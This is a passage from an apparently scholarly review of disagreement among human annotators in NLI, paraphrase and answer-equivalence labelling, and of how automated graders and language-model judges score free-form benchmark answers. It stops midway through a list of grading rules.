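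The usual name for such differences, human label variation, comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). It refers to plausible variation between raters who have given their best judgment. Plank treats lapses of attention separately, as errors. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the raters can't all be right. A single gold label is fine for questions on which people largely agree, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", but it suits other questions badly. If someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", readers can reasonably differ about whether the answer means yes or no.

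Scoring against a single label can also penalise a model for accurately predicting how people's verdicts divide. Suppose 62 of 100 raters choose "entailment" and a model gives that label a probability of 0.62. Kohli (2026) points out in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that a standard test of confidence counts this model as underconfident, because the test treats the majority label as the truth. Plank complains that even researchers who train models on disagreement mostly still test them against gold labels.

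Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, reject some researchers' proposal to avoid the problem by testing only on items that raters agree about. They argue that this discards information and may raise scores only by hiding how hard the task is. They also think it is unnecessary, since methods already exist for scoring a model against several verdicts. Machine translation researchers have long accepted that a sentence has more than one good translation, and their metrics allow several references. Basile and colleagues want evaluations to allow several answers in tasks where the model chooses a label, too.

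This is a good argument against dropping contested pairs without saying so, but a weaker one for keeping every vote. Basile and colleagues trace disagreement to the rater, the item and the occasion. Disagreement from the occasion includes attention slips and changes in one person's answers from day to day, which few evaluators would want to measure. Plank accepts that separating errors from plausible variation is an unsolved problem, and the votes alone won't solve it. If 19 raters say "same" and one says "different", the dissenter may have clicked the wrong button or noticed something the others missed.

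### Separating the readings before labelling

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that predicting label distributions is not enough, because a distribution doesn't explain why people differed. They propose to look for ambiguity in the text first, in four steps:

1. Decide whether either sentence in the pair is ambiguous.
2. Identify the type of ambiguity, such as a word with two senses or an uncertain implication.
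3. Write a separate version of the pair for each plausible reading.
4. Label each version.

One of their examples pairs "John likes Mary" with "John doesn't know Mary". Most readers would call this a contradiction, but the label could be neutral if Mary is a celebrity John admires from a distance. A program following the four steps might rewrite the first sentence as "John is fond of his friend Mary" and "John admires Mary from afar". Only the first rewrite contradicts "John doesn't know Mary". An evaluation could then store two clear labels, each with its reading, instead of a split vote.

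Like the purpose view, this proposal assumes that a pair has a definite label once someone has clarified it enough. But Jayaweera and Dorr keep all the plausible readings, whereas the purpose view uses a stated purpose to select one.

Jayaweera and Dorr concentrate on ambiguity because they think it comes from the text itself, while unclear guidelines are a fault in the task and raters' habits may be plain error. These sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice. In another of their examples, an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when the new building opens", and raters must decide whether it already has a waiting list. They classify disagreement over this example as ambiguity in the text. But it could equally come from raters' habits, since they use that category when some people accept a small, plausible addition to the text and others don't.

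The proposal is also untested. Jayaweera and Dorr know of no data set that marks types of ambiguity in NLI pairs and no program that identifies them. For matching answers, the first step would also have to cover the question, because neither "1998" nor "1 October 1998" has two readings. Raters disagree over the word "when" in the question about BSkyB.

### Predicting a population or a person

Researchers who want to keep the spread of verdicts have taken two approaches. In one, a model predicts the distribution of labels, such as 45% "same" and 55% "different". In the other, often called perspectivist, the model predicts each rater's label. Basile and colleagues describe an early version of the second approach, in which Basile trained a separate model on each simulated rater's labels, tested it against that rater's labels, and averaged the accuracies.

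The two programmes keep different information. A researcher can calculate the distribution of labels from the individual verdicts but can't recover the verdicts from the distribution. Suppose four raters judge two pairs of answers, and each pair gets two votes for "same" and two for "different". Ann and Ben may have accepted both pairs while Carl and Dora rejected both, or Ann and Ben may have accepted only the first pair and Carl and Dora only the second. The label distributions are the same in both cases. In the first case, the raters may be applying a lenient and a strict standard, and a benchmark could report a model's score under each. The second case shows no such pattern, because every rater accepted one pair and rejected the other.

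### The 2025 shared task

A competition called Learning with Disagreements tests both programmes. It ran in 2021 and 2023, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition. The organisers supplied four data sets, and 15 teams submitted predictions.

| Task | Items | Raters | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 500 pairs of questions | 4, who all rated every pair | −5 to 5 |
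| NLI | 500 pairs of sentences | 4 | One or more of the three NLI labels |
| Sarcasm | 7,036 replies to a described situation | 872, with 4 to 6 per item | 1 to 6 |
| Irony | 18,778 social media replies in nine languages | 506, with about 5 per item | Yes or no |

The paraphrase set is the closest to answer matching. Raters scored how closely pairs of questions from Quora paraphrased each other and wrote a short explanation for each score. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) reproduces some of their responses. One rater gave only 3 to "How do I believe in myself more?" and "How can I believe in myself?" because the person asking the second question might have no self-belief at all. The same rater gave −1 to two questions about a new employee's first day that differed only in the company's name, and −5 to two questions on unrelated subjects.

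For the paraphrase and sarcasm scores, the organisers compared predicted and actual distributions by Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting all of the weight by one point on the scale costs 1. Their example is the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", to which the raters gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. Each score carries a quarter of the weight. If a model puts all its weight on 1, close to the mean of 1.25, a quarter of that weight has to move to each of the four scores:

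(2 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.25

No single score does better. Every score from −1 to 4 is at the same distance, and the others are farther away. A model that splits its weight evenly between −2 and 4 comes much closer. The half at −2 moves one point in each direction, to −3 and −1. Of the half at 4, one part stays and the other moves to 5:

(1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

For irony and NLI, where the labels have no order, the organisers used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in weight at each label. On the alien questions it would be 2, the maximum, for the first prediction and 1.5 for the second. Manhattan distance does not reflect how close −2 is to −1 and −3.

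The second task was to predict each rater's own verdict. For the scaled data, the error was the average gap between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the length of the scale, which is 10 points for paraphrases. A model could predict the distribution exactly and still do badly on this task. If it predicted 5 and 4 for the two raters who gave −1 and −3, and −1 and −3 for the two who gave 5 and 4, its Wasserstein distance would be 0, but its average error would be 6.5 points, or 0.65 of the scale.

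Three teams tied for first place in predicting the paraphrase distributions, because the differences between their scores were not statistically significant. The teams were Sorensen and Choi; Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*; and Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Paraphrase results | Distance from the label distribution | Average error per rater, as a share of the scale |
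|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Dang | 0.98 | 0.080 |
| Ignatev and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.134 |
| Sorensen and Choi | 1.20 | 0.119 |
| Baseline: most frequent | 3.23 | 0.362 |
| Baseline: random | 3.35 | 0.367 |

The "most frequent" baseline gave every test pair the same prediction, taken from the training data. All three teams achieved distances more than 60% lower than the baseline's, and their predictions for individual raters were off by about 0.8 to 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. The organisers deliberately kept the baselines simple, so the gap is less impressive than it looks.

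The best result also needs caution, because Nguyen and Dang describe adding each rater's written explanation to the text that their program reads before it predicts that rater's score. If they did this for the test pairs too, as the description implies, the task was much easier, because an explanation such as "The companies are different" reveals a good deal about the score and can only be written after judging the pair. Nguyen and Dang gave the same inputs to a simple program based on word frequencies, which reached a distance of 1.20, level with Sorensen and Choi.

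Sorensen and Choi won both tasks overall, with an average rank of 1.5 across the four data sets. Their system, built on Google's Gemma 3 language model, takes about 35 of a rater's earlier paraphrase scores and explanations as input and predicts how that person will score a new pair. It averages the predictions for the four raters to produce the distribution. When the system had only one earlier score, the distance rose from 1.20 to 2.27. Leaving out the raters' age, gender, nationality and education made no significant difference, though four raters are too few for a good test of whether such information helps.

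These results show that the spread is regular enough to predict, but some of it has little to do with meaning. Ignatev and colleagues prompted language models with ten of each rater's earlier verdicts. They noticed that one rater gave 0 to most non-contradicting pairs, even irrelevant ones, where the others gave negative scores. Two raters may agree that a pair is not a paraphrase but still widen the recorded spread because one writes 0 and the other −4. The scores for the alien questions are harder to explain this way, since two are clearly positive and two are negative. Ignatev and colleagues also found that the models often predicted unanimous verdicts on items that looked straightforward but had divided the raters.

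### Whether four raters are enough

Four people are a very small sample. Suppose half of all careful readers would call a certain pair equivalent. Four readers chosen at random would all agree one time in eight and would split three to one half of the time. An evaluation that stored their votes as the label distribution would be badly wrong in most cases. The competition also had only 50 paraphrase pairs in its test set, and every rater in the test data had already appeared in the training data, so it didn't test whether a system could predict new raters' verdicts.

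One reply is that the four raters' verdicts needn't stand for anyone else's. The perspectivist programme requires only that each person's verdicts follow a pattern, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the paraphrase and NLI sets from the competition. They trained a program to recognise which of the four raters had produced a label and its explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentences being labelled. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the NLI data, the program was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The paraphrase raters were even easier to tell apart.

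Averaging would have removed the differences between raters if they had been random slips. But the program could also use each rater's writing habits, and it would have recognised a rater who consistently misunderstood the instructions just as easily. The stability of these differences rules out carelessness as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that every rater's reading is reasonable. Chen and colleagues don't assume that their findings would apply to larger groups.

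The other reply is to hire more raters. To estimate how many are necessary, Kohli trained NLI models on ChaosNLI with verdicts from 3 to 100 raters per item and compared them with a model trained on majority labels. Training with ten raters per item produced 87% to 95% of the improvement in matching the human distribution that training with all 100 did. The models needed between 20 and 50 raters per item to learn which items divide people most.

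Kohli's experiment also supports the claim that the spread comes partly from the text. Adding the same amount of uncertainty to every training label is cheaper than collecting more verdicts, but models trained this way were poor at predicting which new items would divide people. The correlation between their uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was at most 0.49, compared with 0.64 for models trained on the real distributions. The conclusions held when Kohli trained on 80 of the raters and tested against the other 20, so the models had learned something about the sentences that also applied to raters whose verdicts they had not seen.

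Ten raters may still be too few for an evaluation that reports on single pairs, because sampling errors don't partly cancel out as they do when a model is trained on thousands of items. If the population is evenly divided on a pair, the share of "same" votes has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten raters and 11 with 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) nevertheless recommends about 20 raters per item for measuring how polarised opinion is, because larger groups improved the estimates very little.

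Researchers still have to choose which population to sample, however large the sample is. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of automated judges with a specified set of human verdicts and does not try to recover a hidden true label. That target is clear, but the result depends on whom the researchers asked, since experts and the general public may split differently on the same pair of answers. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish each rater's verdicts and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the raters' backgrounds.

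## How much disagreement remains after careful annotation

If most disagreement is error, it should shrink when researchers screen their raters, collect more votes and let raters check their own work. If it comes from an unstated purpose, more context or clearer instructions should remove it. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on entailment pairs, in which the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. There is less evidence on paraphrase, and even less on pairs of answers.

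### Fifty ratings per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about entailment looks like noise around one true value. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five data sets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers, who rated how likely the hypothesis was on a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). They removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's or who had rated too few pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings so that a habit of using the ends of the slider wouldn't look like disagreement.

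If raters differ only by random error around the same value, their ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian. If they fall into two camps, a mixture of two curves should fit better. Extra curves can also fit noise, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both models to the rest, and checked which model made the ten more probable. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of all pairs the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the set-aside ratings better.

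Some of these splits are understandable. Raters disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether something must be true if a person "confesses" it. But a second curve rules out only independent mistakes, because a third of the raters misreading a sentence in the same way would also produce one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also kept the instructions brief because they wanted to study the inferences people make naturally. The 20% is therefore an estimate of how many pairs still divide raters after screening and repetition, and detailed guidelines might have reduced it.

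They also tested whether raters disagree because each imagines a different context. Starting from 300 pairs of related words, they collected ratings for the words alone, for two sentences that differed only in those words, and for the sentences with a full paragraph of context. Disagreement increased with context, as the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When the context was a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group leaned towards contradiction, while a smaller one stayed neutral.

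Longer texts are more tiring to read, so fatigue could account for some of the extra variance. But random inattention should widen a single curve, and the mixture's advantage over a single curve also grew from words to sentences, though not significantly from sentences to paragraphs. These results count against the hope that any added context will help. They are weaker evidence against the purpose view, because the paragraphs gave raters more detail about the scene but no information about how their judgments would be used.

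### One hundred labels per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a data set with 100 labels collected for each of 4,645 items. Of the items, 1,514 came from SNLI, the photo-caption data set of Bowman and colleagues, and 1,599 from MNLI, a later set that includes letters, fiction and telephone conversations. The other 1,532 are from a different task, in which raters choose the likelier of two explanations for how a situation changed.

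Nie and colleagues screened their raters using easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had chosen the same label. They couldn't remove raters just for disagreeing, since disagreement was what they were studying. Workers had to get five easy items right before they could start, and then did 10 to 12 more as training. After that, about a tenth of their items were hidden tests, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% was removed. About 40% of applicants for the entailment items failed the entry test. The accuracy of those who stayed levelled off at around 92%, so a few stray votes in every 100 may still be mistakes, but mistakes can't explain an even split.

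The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues chose only items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed, which make up about 15% of the SNLI development set (the part set aside for testing models during development) and 16% of the MNLI one. If all other labels are assumed to be unchanged, the changed labels come to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, but nobody collected 100 votes on each of the other items to check. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items with unanimous original labels, the new votes were much less spread out, with an average entropy of 0.31 compared with 0.80 for the selected SNLI items.

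An item's original majority may not hold when more people vote, either because the first label was a mistake or because people are evenly divided. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral, so the extra votes almost certainly corrected a mistake. In another item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that they are "falling to safety". The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new raters split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. The extra votes showed that people are evenly divided on this item, but gave no reason to prefer either label.

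Some of the corrected mistakes come from small samples of readers. If only 7% of readers would choose entailment for an item, about three in 1,000 groups of five will still have exactly three who choose it. A development set of 10,000 items is likely to contain some of these chance majorities, and a rule that selects three-to-two votes will include them.

Nie and colleagues also tested the language models of 2020, which were nearly perfect on the items people agreed on and barely better than guessing on the most divisive ones. Those scores are now out of date, but the difficulty remains because no model can reliably match a majority label that a few votes could reverse.

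### Labels that raters later withdraw

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct estimate of how much disagreement is error. Four raters labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI, giving an item more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each rater read all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

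The raters had given the 500 items 878 different labels in total, and 129 of these, or 14.7%, were errors by this test. Removing them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping a label only if at least two of the other three raters accepted a writer's reason for it. This removed 27% of the labels and raised alpha to 0.69, but deleting labels that other raters reject is almost bound to increase agreement. An average of 1.28 labels per item still remained.

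The two tests can give different results for the same label. In one example, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater chose entailment, clearly by mistake, for a reason that all four raters later rejected. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5, then withdrew the label at least a month later, although two colleagues found the reason convincing. This second label is an error if we go by the rater's own later judgment, but valid if we go by the colleagues' judgment.

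The 14.7% figure could be too low, because a rater who misunderstands a sentence may misunderstand it again a month later. It could also be too high, if raters gave up a defensible reading after seeing a better-written case for another.

The study shows fairly clearly that an unpopular label is often not an error. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers, only 35 were errors by the writers' own later judgment. That is well above the roughly 15 expected from a random choice, but deleting all 100 would also have removed 65 labels that a trained rater still defended.

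Agreement can also hide differences. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 NLI items from the MNLI dataset and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a shared type of reasoning predicted the similarity of two explanations better than a shared label did. Two raters who both say "same" may therefore have applied different criteria, and could disagree on the next pair.

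Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr data to ask whether the raters behaved as if each item had one truth. They modelled what made a rater accept or reject a reason. Of the variation they attributed to a source, an estimated 49% came from how lenient the judging rater was in general, 40% from the item, and 10% from particular pairings, where one rater was unusually ready or reluctant to accept another's reasons. Who had written the reason accounted for only 1%.

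Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual readings describe the data better than a single truth does. The results support this only modestly, because a lenient rater may understand a sentence exactly as a strict one does but have a lower standard for explanations. The pairings are better evidence of shared interpretations, but their contribution is small. With only four raters, any estimate of how much raters differ is also very rough.

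### What causes the splits

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for causes of disagreement in the sentences themselves. They examined 450 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, where an item could belong to more than one.

| Source | Likely cause | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
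| Meaning of the sentences | A likely but uncertain inference | 165 | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd. Does he agree? |
| | A word with a loose or unclear meaning | 124 | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? |
| | Something implied but not stated | 24 | One place sells "some of the most authentic" papyrus. Do others sell it too? |
| | Typos and fragments | 22 | The premise contains only the words "profit rather" |
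| | Something taken for granted | 12 | Does "What changed?" contradict "Nothing changed"? |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Uncertainty about whether the sentences concern the same thing | 75 | Could two relatives both have been Mughal prime minister? |
| | A hypothesis that is a question | 15 | Can one question entail another? |
| | An unclear point in time | 12 | People can't restrict a product's release after it is issued. Could they before? |
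| Raters' habits | Accepting a small addition | 51 | The hypothesis adds "said the report" |
| | Relying on shared words | 8 | Townsfolk make a claim sound convincing. Do they find it convincing? |

Gaps in the guidelines account for 102 of the 508 entries, or 20%. This is a rough estimate of the share that better instructions could settle without changing the task. Instructions could settle more if they imposed rules that did change it. "Ignore small additions" would settle many of the 51 cases involving a small addition, and "accept anything likely" would settle some of the largest group, though raters could still differ about what is likely. The entries are only potential causes of disagreement. On a quarter of the items with a small addition, at least 80 of the 100 raters agreed.

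Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the same split between raters can have different causes. When asked whether Sir James thinks the thing absurd, 63 raters chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. All of them may have thought that he probably did, in which case the vote split because each rater had to choose exactly one verdict. In another item, a place holds about 40,000 people, and raters had to decide whether it "doesn't hold many people". They disagreed about what counts as many. Using a slider, or letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable, could help to tell these cases apart.

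Grammar is another possible cause. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not entail "No animals bark", so words like "no", "every" and "most" might confuse some readers. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to mark such words in the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI. In about 64% of comparisons, raters disagreed more about a hypothesis with such a word than about a hypothesis without one. Choi warns that mistakes by the program could account for most of this difference. The type of hypothesis explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in disagreement, and a model with 20 grammatical features explained 5%. On the 498 items that Choi could also compare with the VariErr data, Choi found no detectable difference in the share of errors.

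In *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), Choi repeated the test on nearly 30,000 items from the full SNLI and MNLI development sets, and the small effect disappeared. Choi had predicted lower agreement on hypotheses with these words, but agreement on them was slightly higher in all seven comparisons. In the comparison with the largest difference, hypotheses with these words had the higher agreement in the equivalent of about 53 of every 100 pairings with hypotheses without them. The full sets have only five votes per item, which makes the measure of agreement coarser, but that would normally weaken an effect without reversing it. Choi's preferred explanation is that the earlier result depended on how Nie and colleagues had selected the items.

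The same caution applies to the error rate in VariErr and to the table of causes, since both come from items on which five raters had already split three to two. Raters disagreed less on the other five-sixths or so of MNLI, and errors probably account for a larger share of that disagreement.

### Agreement on paraphrases

Paraphrase annotation is closer to answer matching, because raters judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus of 5,801 sentence pairs from news articles. Two people judged whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third resolved disagreements. The first two agreed on 84% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.62.

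The criterion was loose, because requiring each sentence to fully entail the other would have left little except near-identical sentences. Most of the pairs that the raters accepted therefore differ in some detail. Attempts to make the task more concrete lowered agreement. Dolan and Brockett added a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, but it frustrated the raters and slowed them down. Listing types of grammatical difference to ignore made agreement collapse in most cases. A firm rule to treat a pronoun and the name it stands for as the same did help.

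This result conflicts with the expectation that detailed instructions produce agreement, as they did in the hate speech experiment of Röttger and colleagues. Perhaps a rule helps raters agree when they can easily tell that it applies, as with pronouns, but otherwise adds another source of disagreement.

The 84% also leaves out differences in days, dates, numbers and sums of money, which matter a great deal in answers. Dolan and Brockett replaced these with placeholders before the raters saw the sentences. The raters couldn't disagree about whether "1998" matches "1 October 1998", because both would have appeared as a date.

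Later corpora cover other kinds of text. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) uses tweets that share a link. *PARADE* (2020) uses raters who know computer science to judge pairs that require that knowledge. The *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) reports two agreement figures for the same annotation work.

| Corpus | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* | An expert with the majority of six crowd workers | 0.74 |
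| *PARADE* | Each rater with the majority label | 0.65 |
| *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* | Each rater with the gold label | 0.62 |
| Dolan and Brockett | One rater with another | 0.62 |
| *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* | One rater with another | 0.41 |

The two Finnish figures show how much measured agreement depends on what is compared. A majority label reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and in *PARADE* each rater is measured against a label that their own vote helped decide. Only the last two rows estimate how often a second careful person would give the same verdict, and they aren't directly comparable because the Finnish raters used more detailed labels than yes or no.

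For both the tweet corpus and *PARADE*, other people also redid the work of raters whose kappa was below 0.4. This is sensible if low agreement is a sign of carelessness, but it also removes raters who consistently apply a different standard, so the data can't show how common they are.

People can disagree even about pairs at the top of a similarity scale. For *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a researcher with a background in semantics and a student judged sentence pairs that already had similarity scores of 4 to 5 out of 5, where a 5 was supposed to indicate a paraphrase. They sometimes agreed that a pair with a 5 was not a paraphrase, and sometimes both accepted a pair with a lower score as one.

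Agreement was lower still on Wegmann and colleagues' interview excerpts, but answer graders have an easier task. They usually compare two short texts and don't have to find a paraphrase inside a longer reply.

### From entailment to pairs of answers

Some of the disagreement about entailment would disappear in answer matching. Jiang and de Marneffe identified 604 ChaosNLI items on which no label received 60 of the 100 votes. On 205 of these, about a third, raters split between neutral and contradiction, and fewer than 20 chose entailment. If raters were asked only whether one answer entails the other, the result would be a fairly clear "no" in all 205 cases. Because both answers respond to the same question, many disputes about whether two sentences describe the same event should also disappear.

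Requiring entailment in both directions can increase or reduce disagreement about whether two answers are equivalent. Suppose 80% of raters think that answer A entails answer B, and 80% think that B entails A. If the same raters accept both, 80% will call the answers equivalent. If the two judgments are independent, only 64% will, so raters will disagree more about equivalence than about either entailment. But if all raters agree that B does not entail A, they will all reject equivalence, even if they disagree about whether A entails B.

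Loose word meanings and small additions are the causes of disagreement most likely to carry over to grading answers. In one item, 97 of 100 raters chose entailment even though the hypothesis added "said the report" and the premise mentions no report. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that overlooking such additions could distort evaluations that test paraphrases by checking entailment in both directions. Someone grading answers might likewise ignore an added detail that a strict criterion would treat as a difference in meaning.

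The best direct figure for answers comes from Bulian and colleagues, whose raters agreed 92% of the time. This suggests that ordinary answer pairs are much less contested than ChaosNLI items, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 8% is error. Two raters would agree on 92% of pairs if every pair had a clear verdict and each rater independently made a mistake about 4% of the time. They would also agree on 92% if nobody made mistakes but 16% of the pairs divided careful readers evenly.

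A study could separate these possibilities by combining the methods that worked for entailment:

1. Draw pairs of answers at random from several benchmarks, with their questions, instead of choosing pairs that have already divided raters.
2. Assign raters at random to three groups. One receives only the question and the answers, the second also receives a written criterion, and the third is told what the verdicts are for.
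3. Ask each rater for a forced choice, and then for every verdict they would consider reasonable.
4. After a month, have the raters judge some of the pairs again and check the reasons they and others gave, as in VariErr.
5. Give the pairs that remain split to a new set of raters.

Each group would need at least 20 raters per pair, and collecting reasons from all of them would be expensive. In VariErr, each rater spent about 41 hours on two rounds covering 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng) notes that the cost may also limit how many plausible labels and explanations such a study can cover. Collecting votes from every rater and reasons from a random subset would be cheaper.

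The error view would gain the most support if raters withdrew their minority verdicts on rereading, even in the group with no criterion or purpose. If the purpose view is right, raters in the second and third groups should agree among themselves much more than those in the first. The case for recording the spread of verdicts would be strongest for pairs on which raters in all three groups still disagreed, the new raters split in similar proportions, and raters on both sides stood by their reasons a month later.

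## Whether contested matches change benchmark scores and rankings

Disagreement about even a few percent of answers can change rankings, because leading models often score within a point of each other. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the SimpleQA benchmark, cut it to 1,000 questions and tested that year's models on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 52.3 and its o3 model scored 51.9. A grader slightly more generous to o3 could have reversed that order.

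### How programs grade free-form answers

The simplest grader is exact match. A program puts the answer and the stored references in lower case, removes punctuation and words like "the", and gives credit only if the answer then equals a reference. A looser version, containment, gives credit if a reference appears anywhere in the answer.

Word overlap gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The F1 score combines them:

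F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two examples from Li and colleagues show that this score is a poor measure of meaning. "Joseph Biden" gets 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", because precision and recall are both one half. "2021" also gets 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021", with a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. The rules in *PEDANTS* count the first answer as right and the second as wrong.

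Trained classifiers learn from earlier verdicts instead. BEM, which Bulian and colleagues trained on their answer pairs, predicts whether people would accept an answer, given the question and a reference answer. The much smaller PEDANTS classifier predicts the question's type (such as "who" or "when") and which written rule applies, then combines these predictions with the word overlap.

Many recent benchmarks use a language model as the judge and give it the question, the reference and the answer, usually with written instructions. To save money, a program often accepts exact matches first and sends only the remaining answers to the model.

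These methods err in different directions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared eight existing graders on answers from five systems, including GPT-4. Two people fact-checked 400 of the answers without seeing the references. Results for six of the graders follow.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
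|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 7% | 67% |
| Containment | 6% | 28% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |
| PEDANTS | 32% | 16% |
| Language model answering yes or no | 3% | 20% |

Exact match rejects most correct answers here, probably because chat systems tend to reply in whole sentences. The language model's 20% is partly due to the references. The model was given only the stored list, which was sometimes incomplete or out of date, while the human checkers looked up the facts. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers originally labeled wrong in the data set were factually correct.

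### Which answers graders disagree about

Many of the errors in the table are plain mistakes, such as rejecting a correct sentence because it is longer than the reference. To find the harder cases, Haas and colleagues set a language model to produce more random output and had it grade each answer ten times with SimpleQA's original instructions. They then read the answers whose grades varied most.

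Approximate numbers were one common type of contested match. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 counted as wrong because the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical reference, in this case 8,199 to 8,365. Counts of up to 50 still have to match exactly, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and those above 10,000 about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

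The ranges make grading more consistent, but they impose cutoffs that people can still dispute. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new range accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, although someone who takes "exact" literally would reject almost all of those values.

Graders also disagree about incomplete answers. *Judging the Judges* gives the example of an answer to "who were the five monarchs of the House of Tudor?" that lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. The human graders marked such underspecified answers wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of them and Llama 3 70B only 23%. Both models rejected more than 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

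Graders also differ on how to treat extra claims. Asked who was governor of Assam until 27 May 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950. Haas and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore such additions unless they contradict the reference. The PEDANTS rules allow them only if they are accurate.

Aliases cause disputes when the list of reference answers is incomplete. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) mentions a question about Beijing's former name, for which the list included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", also a credible answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gap, noticed when many models kept giving a valid synonym that its list lacked. The benchmark uses the majority verdict of three judge models from different companies. This guards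 against the quirks of one judge, but all three could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same incomplete list.

Finally, a model may hedge. Under the instructions of Haas and colleagues, a model asked for the names of Barack Obama's children is wrong if it replies only "Malia", but has "not attempted" the question if it names Malia and adds that it isn't sure about the other child. This distinction is difficult to judge. For *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, researchers compared an automated judge with human experts on whether one model's answers were incorrect or not attempted. Adding examples of the difficult cases to the judge's instructions raised agreement from 75.27% to 97.58%.

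### What the PEDANTS rules leave unsettled

Li and colleagues tried to cover most of these cases in seven rules:

1. Widely known aliases are acceptable.
2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
3. An answer may give less detail than the reference if it includes the essential information.
4. An answer may give more detail if it doesn't contradict the question or the reference.
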